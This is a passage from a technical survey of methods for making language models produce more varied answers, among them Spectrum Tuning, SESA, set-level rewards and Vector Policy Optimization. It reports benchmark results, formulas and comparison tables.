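*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to more than 90 tasks from over 40 data sources. Each training example describes a task and then gives several answers in random order, such as one person's replies to a survey or repeated draws from a normal distribution. Only the answers count towards the loss. Before the first answer, the model has only the description, so it does best by giving every possible answer its proper probability. For later answers, it can use the earlier ones to infer which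 person or distribution they came from. The examples therefore teach the model to treat earlier answers as evidence, not as answers to avoid, even though they look like lists.

The researchers then made 100 separate calls for each of 22 tasks whose answers a program can check. With only a description in the prompt, the tuned Gemma 3 12B gave an average of 40.5 different valid answers, compared with 6.2 for the better of its base and instruction-tuned versions. The corresponding averages were 32.2 and 10.1 for Qwen3 14B, and 37.4 and 24.0 for Llama 3.1 8B.

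Spectrum Tuning also helped models match distributions that were absent from the training data. The tuned models came closer to the target than base models in ten of 21 comparisons, did equally well in ten and did worse in one. On international opinion questions, for example, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from people's answers was 0.077 for Gemma after Spectrum Tuning, compared with 0.094 for the base model and 0.270 for the instruction-tuned one. This is better evidence of transfer than the survey experiment, because the models had not been trained on the target distributions.

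The models tuned to give varied answers did about as well as base models on general tests, but generally worse than instruction-tuned models. They also often ignored precise requests such as "In five words".

### Protecting variety during post-training

Springer and colleagues try to keep the variety of pretraining from disappearing in the first place. In their annotation-anchored training, short tags for features such as topic, place and characters precede each passage of pretraining text. The model learns to write tags and then a passage that fits them. The fine-tuning examples contain tags too, but the loss ignores nearly all of them. With z for the tags, the aim is

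p(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) × Q(y | x, z)

where R, the choice of tags, comes from pretraining and Q, the way of answering, comes from fine-tuning. When someone asks for a story, the model first draws tags and then writes a story to match. Gacha Decoding also settles the main choices before the text, but it needs an external random number generator to do so.

Stories from the 2.5-billion-parameter base model had an entropy of 8.56. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced this to 6.88, and the anchored version reached 8.30, which closes about 85% of the gap. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was almost identical, at 62.3% for the anchored model and 62.4% for the ordinary one. When the fine-tuning data covered only a few topics or character types, ordinary fine-tuning narrowed the output accordingly, and anchored training narrowed it much less.

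The method is hard to apply to existing models because it requires annotated pretraining. Applying only the fine-tuning step to an ordinary model with 1 billion parameters gave an entropy of 7.06, compared with 7.67 for the full method and 6.64 for ordinary fine-tuning.

An easier way to adapt preference tuning is to change which answers it compares. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) has the model write a pool of answers to each prompt and uses a reward to separate good answers from bad ones. The preferred answer is the good one that differs most from the other good ones, and the rejected answer is the bad one most like the other bad ones. Standard DPO then trains the model on this pair. If nine good metaphors for time are about rivers and one is about a weaver, the weaver metaphor is preferred, which works against a bias towards typical text. The goal is for all good answers to have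 similar probabilities. That suits a request for ideas, but if a population's answers split 70/30, it would push the model's answers towards an even split.

In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine varied training data with a random signal. For each prompt, they collect answers from several teacher models and repeatedly pick the answer that adds the most features not yet covered. During training and in every later call, they add random noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt's special markers. A model that has seen several answers to one prompt can learn to use the noise to choose between them.

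On story prompts, the method raised Qwen2.5-7B's diversity from 30.2 to 41.4 and its quality score from 36.1 to 51.0. Verbalized sampling, which needs no training, gave the untrained model similar diversity (42.1) but a quality score of only 42.3. Some of the difference in quality may come from the teachers, because ordinary fine-tuning also raised quality, to 43.7. Removing the noise from the method hardly changed diversity (40.1) but lowered quality to 41.8. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) replaces the noise with explicit markers, and the model learns to link each marker to a different kind of answer.

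### Practice at writing answers in turn

If the answers a model generates separately during reinforcement learning are all the same, their rewards are too, and the model has nothing left to learn from. *The Road Less Traveled* (Kang and Zhang, 2025) introduces SESA, a method that avoids this by having the model write its answers one after another during training.

The first experiment compared ways of sampling without any training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had to guess the province, city and district in China where an alien spaceship had dropped treasure. It named 11 different places in 500 separate calls, 22 in 100 lists of five, and 80 in 50 lists of ten. Lists of ten therefore added far more variety than lists of five, which were still very similar to one another.

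Next, Kang and Zhang hid treasure in 20 places and trained Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for naming any of them. With 16 separate answers per training step, the model found one place and then repeated it, so its coverage (the share of the 20 places it named) stayed at 5%. With 16 answers written in turn, coverage in 32 answers rose to 77%. When they continued training the collapsed model with answers written in turn, its coverage began to rise again.

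Writing full solutions to harder problems one after another would make the context too long, so the model writes only short plans this way and then expands each plan into a solution separately. On AIME 2024, accuracy with one attempt was about the same as with ordinary training, but pass@k was about 9% higher. The table shows success rates on three games, where SESA also chose among moves written one after another.

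| Game | Before training | Ordinary training | With a bonus for randomness | SESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 9% | 16% | 15% | 34% |
| Countdown (arithmetic) | 15% | 50% | 53% | 57% |
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid) | 19% | 21% | 21% | 26% |

On Countdown, the model trained with the randomness bonus had also stopped improving, and it solved hardly more problems in 16 attempts than in one. Switching to SESA made its answers varied again and allowed it to resume improving.

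The trained models answer in ordinary single calls, so training with joint generation improved independent sampling. During training, the model writes each plan after seeing the earlier ones, but the update changes the probability of the answer given the question alone. A rare answer that the model finds only by avoiding its usual ones can therefore become more likely in a separate call.

### Rewards for a whole set

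SESA still rewards every answer individually. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, reward a list of K answers as a unit. If cᵢ is 1 when answer i is correct and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = Σ cᵢ

An additional rule requires the answers to differ. In a second version, the model also states its confidence qᵢ in each answer, and the reward includes a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

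R = Σ cᵢ − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

Suppose a model suggests tuberculosis, pneumonia and bronchitis with confidences of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only tuberculosis and bronchitis are plausible diagnoses. The penalty is (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.49)/3 ≈ 0.31, so the reward is about 2 − 0.31 = 1.69.

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical diagnoses and on the programming problems in MBPP, using sets of three answers and no confidence penalty. In the table, "top answer" means the first answer in a list, or a randomly chosen answer when the answers come from separate calls.

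| Training and prompt | Diagnoses: correct per set | Top answer right | Tokens | Programs: correct per set | Top answer right | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, separate calls | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 | 0.98 | 29% | 512 |
| Single answers, list prompt | 0.67 | 42% | 695 | 0.95 | 35% | 695 |
| Sets, list prompt | 0.79 | 42% | 677 | 1.35 | 49% | 235 |

Repeated correct diagnoses appear to be counted only once. A list prompt without the training produced less than a third of the gain on diagnoses and none on programs, so the training taught the model something that the prompt could not elicit. The training also made the top diagnosis less reliable than single-answer training did, which matters to anyone who reads only the first suggestion.

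Programs count as different if their syntax trees differ at all, so they are less varied than they seem. In an example from the paper, two of three "different" programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and differ only in which intermediate results they store.

Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, argue that this kind of reward gives a model the ability to vary its answers but little incentive to do so. Their method applies to tasks with several partial scores, such as the separate tests of a program. For an answer y, r(y) is the list of its scores and w a random set of weights that add up to 1. The reward for a set S is

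R(S) = average over w of the highest w · r(y) in S

Suppose program A passes only the first of two tests and scores (1, 0), program B passes only the second and scores (0, 1), and program C, a compromise, scores (0.6, 0.6). With equal weights, C is the best single answer, at 0.6 versus 0.5 for A or B. If the weights vary and a set is scored by its best program, two copies of C still score 0.6, but A and B together average 0.75, because one of them does well whichever test has more weight.

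On four tasks, models trained this way matched or beat models given the strongest ordinary training when judged by the best of several attempts, and their lead grew with the number of attempts. However, the reward distinguishes answers only by their scores, so two different stories with equal scores count as the same. If each answer gets only one score, the reward depends only on the best answer in the set.

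A group of separate answers can also share one reward, as in *Poly-EPO* (2026). Because each answer is generated without the others in context, this trains the distribution that separate calls sample from, as in the example of A and B. DQO, another such method, bases the reward on the determinant of the answers' similarity matrix. For two answers with similarity s, this is 1 − s², which is 0 for identical answers and 1 for unrelated ones. DARLING multiplies measures of quality and diversity, so an answer with zero quality earns no reward for being unusual. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* also rewards the diversity of a group, after further pretraining on creative writing. The reward targets particular features of the stories, but the stories' embeddings also moved further apart.

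### Data needs and transfer between regimes

Rewarding a model for correct sets of answers requires a way to recognise good answers, but not a sample of a population. This makes it practical for code and diagnoses, but not for opinions. These rewards also don't teach the model how common each answer should be. In Puri and colleagues' method, the confidences estimate whether an answer is correct, not how many people would give it. To reproduce a 70/30 split in a population, a model needs data about that population, or enough experience with similar ones to estimate the split.

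The evidence for transfer to new tasks is also stronger for training that changes the answers a model gives in separate calls. Tuning towards even distributions and Spectrum Tuning both improved results on kinds of task absent from the training data. Puri et al. and Bahlous-Boldi et al. trained and tested their models on the same kinds of problem, so a model that lists diagnoses well may not do the same for story ideas.

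Whether variety carries over between joint and independent generation seems to depend on which probabilities the training changes. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by counting only some of the answers in each training example. The table gives averages over their three models.

| Answers that count in training | Different valid answers in 100 calls, description only | The same with three examples in the prompt | Divergence from target distributions |
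|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 5.8 | 44.2 | 0.083 |
| First only | 37.9 | 44.0 | 0.067 |
| Last only | 17.1 | 39.6 | 0.103 |
| All | 36.7 | 49.2 | 0.069 |

When prompts contained no examples, training only on the last answer, which always follows others, increased variety less than half as much as training only on the first. It also made the models match target distributions less closely than the base models did. Training only on the first answer brought no improvement when the prompt already contained examples. SESA avoids the weaker gain on prompts without examples because its update applies to the answer given only the question.

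Rewards for whole lists have no such link to separate calls. Puri and colleagues drew ten lists of three diagnoses from a model trained on lists and found about eight different diagnoses, compared with four in 30 separate calls to the model trained on single answers. Those eight could come from variety within each list, between lists, or both. Asking the list-trained model for one diagnosis at a time would show whether its separate answers had also become more varied.
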